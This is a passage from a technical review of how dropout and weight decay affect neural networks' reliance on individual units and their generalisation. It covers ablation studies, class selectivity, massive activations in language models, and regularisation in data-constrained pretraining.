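Suppose training with a dropout rate of 0.1 has led a network to keep three copies of each feature. Dropout removes all three copies of a given feature in only about one training step in a thousand, so the network gains almost nothing from a fourth. The table gives the chance that a prediction still has at least one copy of every feature it needs when an experimenter deletes units at random.

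| Share of units deleted | Prediction needs one feature | Prediction needs 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 30% | 97% | 58% |
| 50% | 88% | 7% |

When the fraction of units ablated matches the dropout rate used in training, both kinds of prediction still work. When more units are ablated, the prediction that needs 20 features soon fails, even though the network has the same number of copies of each feature.

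Morcos and colleagues tested their argument with fully connected networks trained on MNIST at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with either correct or completely shuffled labels. Deleting units barely affected any network's training accuracy until the fraction deleted exceeded the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels soon lost accuracy. Networks trained on correct labels lost much less, and the loss was similar across dropout rates.

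Their conclusion that dropout does not prevent over-reliance beyond the training rate therefore rests mainly on networks that had only noise to learn. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) examined correct labels over a wider range. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley trained networks with two to five hidden layers on MNIST, without weight decay, and also applied dropout during testing, at a separately chosen rate. For each combination of rates, they averaged over 20 training runs and 100 random masks per trained network.

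They located the breaking point by testing whether more training data helped. At low test dropout rates, test loss fell as the training set grew from 10,000 to 60,000 images, but above a critical rate it rose with training set size. Networks trained at a dropout rate of 0.1 had a critical rate of about 0.6, so they tolerated far more deletion than was applied in training. Training at a rate of about 0.25 raised the critical rate to 0.7. At training rates above about 0.7, the networks could no longer learn the task.

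Dropout let these networks tolerate more deletions, but even those trained with little dropout tolerated many. This fits the table above if a network that has learned real patterns needs fewer features for each prediction than one that has memorised its training data. Both experiments deleted units at random, so neither rules out that a few particular units matter much more than the rest.

### Batch normalisation and class selectivity

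Morcos and colleagues found stronger protection from batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each unit's inputs to a common average and spread across a batch of examples. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to the deletion of units than networks without it, even though the step is meant to speed up training and does not delete units itself.

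To find out how their units differed, the researchers used the class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for herons and 2 for other animals has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that is active for only one.

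Class selectivity measures neither strong activation nor large contribution. A unit with an average activation of 0.06 for its preferred class and 0.02 for the others would still have an index of 0.5, and the formula does not include the unit's outgoing weights. Morcos and colleagues add that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score. Batch normalisation lowered units' selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class labels, which also counts information about several classes.

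They then deleted single units to see whether selective ones matter more. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in test loss after its deletion was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so deleting more selective units tended to do less harm. Selective units were also no more important than others in the ImageNet network. They suggested that high selectivity might even be harmful.

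### Units that matter for a few classes

A unit can have little effect on a network's overall accuracy and still matter a lot for particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed this with AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

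For each class, they also deleted units one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt that class most. Five deletions lowered accuracy on the class by an average of 28 points and ten lowered it by more than 40, while deleting the same number of random units had almost no effect. Deleting a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in the class it affected most. The network therefore relied on many units for the task as a whole but mainly on a few for each class, like the earlier example of a network with ten units for each kind of animal.

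Zhou and colleagues tested whether dropout changes this. The original network used dropout only in its fully connected layers, so they trained another version that also dropped half of the channels in the last convolutional layer at each step. In this version, deleting any one of these channels after training did much less damage to the class it affected most, so dropout had spread class-specific information across the layer, as textbooks predict.

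However, the network was two percentage points less accurate, and single units in the layer below had become more important to particular classes. Dropout had moved some of the reliance on single units to a layer where it was not applied. Fewer of the layer's units matched a recognisable visual concept such as a bed, so the network also became harder to interpret.

### Training against selectivity

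Ablation measures how much a trained network relies on a selective unit, but a network trained without selective units might perform just as well. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding the average selectivity index of all hidden units to the training loss. A coefficient α set whether training lowered or raised selectivity, and how strongly.

In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a penalty that reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was the same as without the penalty, and it fell below that level only when selectivity was reduced further. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

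Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest coefficient tested. At α = 5, the Tiny ImageNet network reached only about 25% accuracy. The drop was not simply a result of units being silent for most images, and letting the network train before applying the full pressure to be selective made little difference.

The researchers also checked whether the low-selectivity networks were still selective in combinations of units. The most selective weighted combinations of activations they found also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the result applies to directions as well as single units. A lower selectivity index does not by itself mean that a network relies on more features, because the index ignores outgoing weights. The results do show that image classifiers need much less specialisation in their units than they usually develop. A later section covers whether selective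 units help early in training.

### Redundancy without dropout

Wide networks can also be redundant without dropout. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer, and trained a new linear classifier on those units for another task. On CIFAR-10, a classifier using 20% of the 2,048 units in that layer of a 50-layer network came within five percentage points of the accuracy of one using all of them.

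Redundancy varied by task. The researchers could keep 90% of the original accuracy after discarding 90% of the units for CIFAR-10 or for cat and dog breeds, half for CIFAR-100, and only 20% for 102 kinds of flower. Discarding units reduced accuracy mainly on a few classes.

They then trained nine more networks, eight with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and one with an explicit penalty on correlated activations. The redundancy hardly changed, though one would expect both methods to spread information more widely. Layer width had a much larger effect. When the last hidden layer had only eight units, the new classifier needed nearly all of them.

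This is weaker evidence about reliance than ordinary ablation, because the researchers trained a new classifier after removing units. Ordinary ablation keeps the original output weights, which may depend on the missing units. A layer can contain many copies of the same information while the classifier above it uses only one. Dropout could change how the classifier uses the copies without changing how many there are.

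### Why dropout makes activations sparser

Dropout also makes activations sparser, which seems to contradict the idea that it spreads reliance. Srivastava and colleagues (2014) compared two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on MNIST. Each had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, and they reconstructed new images about equally well. The average activation was about 2.0 without dropout and about 0.7 with dropout at a rate of 0.5. Rescaling alone could explain the lower average, but the distribution also changed, with most activations in the dropout network close to zero and few large.

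Activations can become sparser while reliance becomes less concentrated. For example, suppose a layer has ten units and the output should be 4. Without dropout, six units might be active, with contributions of 5, −4, 6, −5, 3 and −1, which add up to 4. With dropout, four units might be active, each contributing 1.

With squared error and q = 0.5, the dropout penalty is the sum of the squared contributions, which is 112 for the layer with six active units and 4 for the layer with four. Dropout therefore discourages large activations that only cancel others. Deleting the strongest of the six units changes the output from 4 to −2, while deleting any one of the four changes it from 4 to 3. The layer with four active units is both sparser and less dependent on any single unit.

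Sparser activations alone would not achieve this. A layer that produced the output of 4 from a single unit would be even sparser, but removing that unit would eliminate the whole output.

### A few enormous activations in language models

The most extreme known cases of dependence on a few strong activations are in large language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes on for every token (a word or part of a word). In one example from LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the largest of about 40,000 activations was around 2,600, while the typical size was 0.2. At most four activations were massive, and they always occurred in the same two positions of the hidden state, only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

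Setting these four activations to zero in the layer where they first appear raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, from 5.5 to infinity on Wikipedia articles. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of activations of typical size had no effect.

When they instead replaced each massive activation with its average value over 100 texts, perplexity and accuracy stayed the same. The model needs these large values but hardly uses their variation from one text to another, so they act as a bias, a constant added regardless of the input, and carry almost no information about the text. By the definitions in the first section, the model's reliance on them is highly concentrated, but they hardly count as features.

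Setting a unit to zero is therefore not always a fair test of how much a network uses the information in it. In the convolutional networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, however, setting a channel to its average did more damage than setting it to zero. Zero is a common value for a ReLU channel, but the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are never near zero.

Massive activations are connected to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of a model's attention but carry little meaning. Each token's attention weights over itself and earlier tokens must sum to 1, and according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), sinks absorb attention that the layer has no other use for. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations draw attention to their tokens, which then add nearly the same constant to the attention output at every position. When they gave a small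 GPT-2 model extra parameters to supply such a constant directly, it trained to the same performance without developing massive activations.

In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) traced the concentration to a few units in one early layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. They found the five units with the largest activations for the token that marks the start of a text, and set the weights leading into those units to zero. In Llama-3-8B this removes about 41,000 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. In a second test, they kept those five units and deleted all the others in the block, which removes thousands of times as many weights. The table gives the average accuracy on five tests.

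| Model | Intact | Five units deleted | Only those five kept in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

Because every other layer stayed intact in both tests, the experiment supports the claim that the chosen block's most important function is to produce the massive activations. This is narrower than Oh and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining concentrates learning on these weights. Not all models have this dependence. Gemma-2 models, which have extra normalisation steps after each block, lost almost nothing when the researchers deleted the corresponding units, and did not have attention sinks.

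### What dropout and weight decay do to them

Weight decay does not prevent these extremes and may encourage them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that sinks form even without weight decay, and in more attention heads (the parallel components of an attention layer) as decay gets stronger. But very strong decay interferes with training and leads to fewer sinks or none. These experiments did not measure the size of activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) follows massive activations through training and attributes their growth to weight decay. This fits the theoretical result that decay on several layers favours one strong path over several weak ones, although that result does not cover attention layers.

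Learning rate also affects how large these activations become. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), raising it fourfold, from 0.000075 to 0.0003, increased the largest activation from 1,447 to 3,818 and lowered perplexity from 11.8 to 10.1. Raising it fourfold again reduced the largest activation to 2,723 but barely changed perplexity. The size of these activations is therefore a poor guide to how well a model predicts text.

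There is less evidence on dropout in pretraining. Oh and colleagues found that deleting the strongest units harmed Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, less than the smaller Phi-3-mini. They suggest that dropout on the outputs of Phi-3-medium's attention and feed-forward blocks, combined with longer pretraining, made it less dependent on these units. But the two models also differ in size, and the developers did not publish the details of their dropout settings. A proper test would train the same model with and without dropout.

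Oh and colleagues ran such a comparison for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They used LoRA and DoRA, two methods that freeze the model's weights and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. At each step, their method, MacDrop, zeroes a random subset of the frozen weights that lead into the five strongest units. The dropout rate falls steadily from 0.8 to zero by the end of training, when the model runs with all its original weights.

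After fine-tuning, they deleted the three strongest units and measured average accuracy on the same five tests.

| Model | Adapter | Without MacDrop | With MacDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | LoRA | 40.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | DoRA | 40.3% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-7B | DoRA | 56.4% | 73.3% |

The frozen weights were identical in both conditions, so the adapters must have learned to supply part of what the deleted units normally provide. The protection was much larger with DoRA than with LoRA. The test deleted some of the same units that MacDrop had targeted. Accuracy without any deletion changed little, rising from 76.1% to 76.4% for Llama-3-8B with DoRA.

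With a constant rate throughout fine-tuning, dropout could raise accuracy slightly above the level without dropout only when it was applied to the massive weights alone, not to all the weights in the same two matrices or to all except the massive ones. Even on the massive weights, a rate of 0.85 or more lowered accuracy, because the adapter had learned to work with a damaged model instead of the intact one used after fine-tuning.

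## Effects on generalisation, from small datasets to language model pretraining

Ablation shows how much a trained network relies on particular units, but people usually choose the dropout rate and weight decay strength by the error on unseen data. How much dropout and weight decay reduce that error depends mostly on how often training repeats the same examples.

### Early gains on images, speech and text

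When Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012, they tested it on images, speech and text, usually dropping half of the hidden units. The table gives error rates on test data.

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, network pretrained without labels | 1.18% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | 48.6% | 42.4% |
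| TIMIT speech recordings | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Reuters news articles, 50 topics | 31.05% | 29.62% |

The ImageNet network had dropout in only one of its layers, which was enough to beat the previous best result, an error of 45.7%.

On MNIST without pretraining, also dropping 20% of the input pixels reduced errors from the 130 mentioned in the first section to about 110. The network without dropout in that comparison came from other researchers, and the dropout networks also had a very high starting learning rate and the cap on incoming weights, so it was unclear how much of the gain came from dropout itself.

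In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues trained one MNIST architecture with different regularisers. Test error was 1.62% with an L2 penalty, 1.35% with a cap on incoming weights, 1.25% with dropout and an L2 penalty, and 1.05% with dropout and the cap. Adding dropout lowered the error by 0.37 percentage points with the L2 penalty and 0.30 with the cap. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had an error of 14.3% with dropout in its fully connected layers and 12.6% with dropout in every layer.

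In an experiment that varied the number of training digits, dropout brought no improvement with 100 or 500 digits, because the network could overfit despite the noise. The gain grew with more examples, then shrank.

### Networks without the regularisers

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained Inception V3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet with regularisers switched on and off to see how much generalisation depended on them. They varied dropout, weight decay and data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for instance by cropping them or changing their brightness.

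| Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 92.2% | 77.8% |
| yes | no | no | 92.3% | 73.0% |
| no | no | yes | 90.6% | 67.2% |
| no | no | no | 99.5% | 59.8% |

The network generalised well even without regularisation, since random guessing would reach only 0.1% accuracy. Augmentation alone added 13 points. Dropout and weight decay together added about five more, cutting the remaining error rate by nearly a fifth.

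Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay changed test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between −0.3 and +1.6 points across five networks, while random cropping added three to four points wherever they tried it. When they trained Inception V3 on ImageNet with random labels, it learned 91% of the labels with dropout and weight decay, and 95% without them. The regularisers improved accuracy on real labels but did not remove the network's ability to memorise, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

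Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need Weight Decay and Dropout?*, tested whether data augmentation could replace both regularisers. They trained two convolutional networks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without dropout and weight decay. Light augmentation flipped and shifted the images. Heavier augmentation also rotated, stretched and sheared them and changed their contrast and brightness.

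With augmentation, the smaller network often did better without weight decay and dropout. The larger one, a wide residual network with 36.5 million parameters, lost only 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on CIFAR-100 without them. The comparison also favoured the regularised networks, because the learning rates and other settings came from papers that had tuned them with both regularisers on.

Augmentation gives the network knowledge about the data that dropout and weight decay do not. For example, training on flipped photographs of herons teaches it that herons can face either way. This may be why dropout and weight decay contribute less once augmentation is used, although neither experiment tested this explanation.

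The effect of weight decay also depends on the number of passes over the data. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer network on subsets of a five-million-image version of CIFAR-10. Every run processed five million images in total, ranging from 500 passes over 10,000 images to a single pass over the full set. With many passes, the network reached zero training error with or without weight decay, but weight decay lowered the test error. With a single pass, training and test error were nearly the same, and weight decay sped up training and slightly improved accuracy.

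### Pretraining on text that the model sees once

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and developers judge pretraining by the validation loss, the average cross-entropy on text held back from training. When text is plentiful, the model sees each passage about once, so the training loss already estimates the loss on new text and there is hardly any overfitting to prevent.

Early language models used dropout nonetheless. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a rate of 0.1, whereas the developers of the later LLaMA models do not report using any. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether leaving it out is better. They pretrained BERT-base, a model that fills in masked words, on ten billion tokens of web text, and two Pythia models, which predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They used dropout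 rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 in the attention and feed-forward blocks, and in some runs applied dropout only for the first 35% of training.

The models without dropout had the lowest loss and were better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. After fine-tuning, they were also better at answering questions about a passage and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Results worsened as the dropout rate increased. Using dropout only at the start of training, which the next section covers, also gave worse results than using none.

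Dropout can in principle help even when a network makes only a single pass over its training data. In Mori and Mignacco's analysis, a student network trained on a new example at every step still benefited from dropout when the labels were noisy enough. In the Pythia and BERT experiments, any such benefit was smaller than the harm from training with part of the network missing.

Liu and colleagues then looked for a difference in how the BERT models store facts. They represented each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. Within each relation they shuffled the objects, so an edited model might have to answer that the capital of France is Rome, however the question is worded. They edited the models with MEND, which turns the gradient for a new fact into a change to the model's weights, and with ReFT, which changes the model's hidden activations.

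With enough pretraining, the model without dropout was easier to edit with MEND, by a small but statistically significant margin over five runs. With ReFT there was no significant difference. The paper's explanation is that dropout leads to several independent copies of each fact, so an edit that reaches one copy leaves the others in place. This would fit the theory that dropout encourages backups, but the study did not test for these copies. The model without dropout was also the better language model, which might make it easier to edit for other reasons. A more direct test would be to delete the units that supply a fact and check whether others take over.

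Evidence on weight decay in single-pass training is mixed. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that weight decay did not help models with one billion parameters that saw 96 billion tokens once, and that training converged faster without it. This held for both ordinary models and diffusion language models, which learn to restore randomly masked tokens anywhere in a text. D'Angelo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a slightly lower final loss with decay of 0.1 or 0.3 than with none. In their runs, decay made the loss worse for most of training and better only near the end, so comparing convergence speed and comparing final losses can favour different settings.

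Han and colleagues found that the best weight decay strength also depends on whether the model is fine-tuned after pretraining. They pretrained models on 20 or 140 tokens of text per parameter with different decay strengths, then fine-tuned each one. The table shows which of these strengths gave the lowest validation loss after pretraining and which gave the best average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

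| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model that was slightly worse at predicting text became the better one after fine-tuning. Weight decay above the usual 0.1 also helped on five tests of language understanding and common sense and on a safety task, but a decay of 10 substantially damaged pretraining.

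A weight decay strength of 1.0 worked best for the models with 20 tokens per parameter, and it also roughly halved the rank of the query-key product in a model with about one billion parameters. So in these experiments, later performance improved while part of the attention layers had fewer directions. If weight decay helped by spreading a model's reliance, one would expect more directions, though the rank of one product is a narrow measure of that spread.

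### Repeating a limited set of text

Developers may soon have more computing power than they need to train on all the fresh text available. They can then repeat the text they have, which is called data-constrained training. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated with fresh text using one fixed training recipe. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text of the same length, but later passes were worth less and eventually did harm. With a fixed set of one billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with two billion parameters. Larger models start to overfit sooner, and regularisation could help with this.

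In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, more parameters or more passes over the data eventually raised the validation loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then searched for the best combination of learning rate, number of passes and weight decay at each model size.

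| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes over the text | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

The best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value for the two largest models and eight times for the smallest. With these settings, the loss fell steadily with model size, and a fitted curve levels off at 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The best loss with the standard recipe was 3.75. The extrapolation is short, since the curve already puts the 1.4-billion-parameter model at about 3.47. The researchers estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.1 times as much text to match that model.

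Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, confirmed the effect with 100 million tokens. A model with 257 million parameters had a validation loss of 3.88 with a weight decay of 0.1 and 3.42 with strong decay. Strong decay lowered the perplexity, the loss converted to an effective number of equally likely next tokens, from 48 to 31.

Not all of this difference is due to weight decay, because the stronger recipe also had a newly tuned learning rate and number of passes. The diffusion language models in the same study give a cleaner comparison, because Xu and colleagues changed only the decay strength, using the value they had tuned for the ordinary models. The loss fell from 3.60 to 3.48. Earlier researchers had found that diffusion models learn more than ordinary ones from repeated text, but that advantage disappeared when both used strong decay.

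Dropout, which did harm in single-pass training, becomes useful when the training text repeats. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a model with 600 million parameters for 120 passes over three billion tokens. The standard weight decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting. Average accuracy on six tests of language and common sense was 46.8% with that setting, 50.0% with a weight decay of 0.5, and 51.3% with a dropout rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers. Much of dropout's lead over the stronger decay came from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy was 56.6% with dropout and 50.8% with the stronger decay.

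The effect of dropout depended on both its rate and where it was applied. A rate of 0.3 in the feed-forward layers also worked well, but 0.5 was too high. In the attention layers, a rate of 0.1 stopped the validation loss from rising but didn't improve the test scores much. Gao and colleagues tried weight decay only up to 0.5, and results improved as they increased it throughout that range. Kim and colleagues settled on 3.2 for a model of the same size, though trained on far less text, so a decay above 0.5 might have matched dropout.

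### Masked inputs

Dropout can also act on the text itself, by hiding random tokens from the model. Xu and colleagues call their version masked-input regularisation. For each passage, the model predicts the next token twice, once from the original text and once from a copy in which a special mask token replaces a random share of the tokens. The training loss is

loss on the original text + c · (loss on the masked text)

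where c is a fixed coefficient. After training the model reads ordinary text, and the architecture does not change. The price is about twice as much computation per step.

When added to strong weight decay, masking lowered the validation loss at every model size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and in all five matched runs. The gain was small, about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The researchers estimate that masking helps as much as having 1.3 times as much text. It also helped on computer code, even though they had tuned the settings only on web text.

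Xu and colleagues explain the effect theoretically with a simplified model of text. Each passage contains general features that predict the next token in any text and specific features that identify only that passage, such as a rare name that occurs in one document. A model that has read the document 16 times can use the name to recall what comes next, which lowers the training loss but doesn't help on new text. Xu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, ordinary training can produce a model that relies almost entirely on the specific features. If masking sometimes hides the name, the model has to learn the general features as well, and the benefit of masking grows with model size.

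The predictions of the 1.4-billion-parameter models fit this account. Masking improved the loss by at least 1 on 6.6% of the validation tokens and worsened it by at least 1 on 5.4%. Where it helped most, the correct next token was often a common word or a comma, but the text before it contained something unusual, such as a rare name, a mixture of scripts, a broken-up word or leftover web code. Presumably the ordinary model gave too much weight to this unusual text. These results are evidence about which inputs a model uses, but not about whether its hidden units contribute more evenly.

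The gain from masking is larger when weight decay is weak. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens, with a weight decay of only 0.033. Its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes and then rose. Masking 15% of the input tokens lowered the minimum to 3.910. This gain is several times the largest that Xu and colleagues measured when they combined masking with strong decay. The models, texts and masking schemes differ, but the comparison suggests that masking and weight decay have partly the same effect.

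Replacing 15% of the tokens with random other ones worked better still, with a minimum loss of 3.841 after 28 passes. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mask token marks a gap, while the model has to work out from context that a random token is wrong. A wrong token also teaches the model not to rely completely on any single token. Dropout does not teach this, because a dropped unit outputs zero rather than a false signal. The best combination also trained the model to predict some texts backwards and some tokens further ahead, and reached a loss of 3.805.

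### Ensembles

Kim and colleagues got better results from the same 200 million tokens by training an ensemble, a group of models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. They averaged the models' output scores before converting them to probabilities. For large budgets, training two models with 300 million parameters worked better than training one with 600 million. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of infinite size.

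Ensembles did better when their members were trained with more passes and less weight decay than is best for a model used alone. Doubling the passes and halving the decay worked at almost every scale. For an ensemble of infinitely many 300-million-parameter models, this change lowered the estimated loss from 3.34 to 3.27. With infinitely many models of infinite size, the estimate was 3.17. These estimates extrapolate from ensembles of up to five models, but an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

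Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li to explain why ensembles help. The theory applies when several features could each identify the right answer and the best predictions use all of them. A single network tends to learn one of these features, as in gradient starvation, and networks with different starting weights learn different ones. An ensemble therefore covers features that its individual members miss. If this is right, strong weight decay did not make a single model use all the available features, because if it had, ensembling would have helped little. Less decay would let the members overfit in different ways, and averaging would cancel much of the resulting error.

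The gain could also come from random errors cancelling out, even if the members all used the same features. Kim and colleagues measured losses, not the features that the members used.

One of their follow-up experiments shows that a single model can hold most of what an ensemble learns. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, whose loss was 3.32, and trained a new model of the same size as one member on this text together with the original. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. Lack of capacity therefore does not explain why ordinary training, even with the best weight decay, gives a higher loss.

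### Whether spreading causes the gains

The experiments so far compare losses and accuracies. Connecting these results to reliance on a few features requires knowing why dropout and weight decay lower the error. The strongest evidence that reliance matters comes from dropout.

Dropout trains randomly thinned networks to give the correct label, and it discourages the full network from depending on units that may be missing. Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, kept only the second effect. They trained the full network on the MNIST labels and penalised changes in its predicted class probabilities when units were randomly masked, so the thinned networks were never trained to predict labels.

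This network had a test error of 1.08%, averaged over five runs. The same architecture with ordinary dropout had 1.05%, a difference of three digits out of 10,000. The penalty measures nearly the same thing as an ablation experiment, so here penalising reliance directly was enough to reproduce dropout's accuracy. Bachman and colleagues take this as evidence that dropout works by discouraging co-adaptation.

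The result doesn't show whether the network became robust by learning more features or more copies of the same ones, since either would keep its output steady under random masks. The penalty also makes the thinned networks behave alike, whereas an ordinary ensemble benefits from differences among its members. Dropout is therefore a poor substitute for the ensembles that Kim and colleagues trained, even though its inventors presented it as a way to average many networks with little computation.

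Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, found that a penalty on reliance explains only part of dropout's benefit. Dropout adds this penalty to the average loss, but it also makes each training step noisier, because every step uses one random mask. They reduced the noise by averaging the gradient over k masks per example, and the results got worse. The average loss that training minimises is the same for every k, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference.

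In recurrent language models trained on two small text collections, validation perplexity worsened sharply as k, the number of dropout masks averaged over, increased. Averaging over four masks leaves a quarter of the noise variance, so the researchers added back the other three quarters. They took the difference between the gradients for two fresh masks, which has a mean of zero and twice the variance of a single mask's gradient, and scaled it to supply the missing amount. Training with four masks then performed as well as ordinary dropout.

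The penalty also mattered, since a model trained with 32 masks per example overfitted less than one without dropout. The gain therefore has at least two sources. The noise might change how a network spreads its reliance across features, but perplexity does not measure this.

D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay helps almost entirely by changing the course of training. In one experiment they trained image classifiers with the same decay but different learning rates, then lowered the learning rate to the same small value for all. The networks ended with the same weight size and training loss but different test errors, so weight size cannot explain the difference.

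One proposed explanation is that weight decay keeps the weights from growing, which keeps the training loss from approaching zero while the learning rate is high. SGD's steps then stay noisy, and the noise steers the network towards solutions whose output changes less when the weights change. The strength of this effect depended on the product of the learning rate and the decay strength, and settings with the same product gave similar test errors.

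The settings that Kim and colleagues chose for language models show a similar regularity. The product of learning rate and weight decay in their table is 0.0024, 0.0048, 0.0032 and 0.0032, so it varies only twofold between model sizes, while the decay strength varies fourfold. Four values from a coarse search with a different optimiser are weak evidence, but they suggest that 30 times the usual decay shrinks the weights less than 30 times as fast when the learning rate is lower.

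In single-pass language model training, D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay acts like a higher learning rate. It keeps the weights small, so each step changes them by a larger proportion. A step of length 0.1 changes a weight vector of length 10 by 1% and one of length 5 by 2%. The researchers trained GPT-2 without decay and adjusted the learning rate at every step so that its ratio to the size of the weights matched that of a run with decay. The loss followed the same curve throughout, but only with high-precision numbers. In the lower-precision format that developers normally use, the run without decay broke down, so decay also keeps training stable.

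The GPT-2 runs repeated hardly any data, so these experiments do not settle the question for data-constrained pretraining, where the gains from decay are largest. An explanation through training dynamics is also compatible with one through reliance on a few features. Noise or larger steps could lead a network to use more features, which could be why it generalises.

Sager and colleagues' network with equalised gradients and Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet with extra dropout, both described earlier, spread reliance more evenly but each lost about two points of accuracy. Neither result shows that spreading reliance is harmful in general, because each intervention also changed how well the network could learn.

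### What a causal test would have to measure

To test the textbook explanation, an experimenter would train the same model on the same limited set of text for many passes, with and without the regulariser. They would then measure each trained model's loss on new text and its reliance on a few units. To measure reliance, they would delete units in order of effect, strongest first, because random deletion can easily miss the few that matter most. They would also have to distinguish a model that uses many features from one that uses many copies of the same feature, for instance by removing a feature from the input text and from every unit that responds to it.

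Those measurements would show whether lower loss and wider reliance occur together. To test whether one causes the other, an experiment would have to change reliance while holding the regulariser's other effects fixed. For weight decay, this means matching the ratio of learning rate to weight size between the models with and without decay, as D'Angelo and colleagues did. For dropout, it means adding the same amount of gradient noise to the model without dropout, as Wei and colleagues did. A penalty on concentrated reliance could then push the unregularised model to spread its reliance evenly, and the opposite penalty could keep reliance concentrated in the regularised model.

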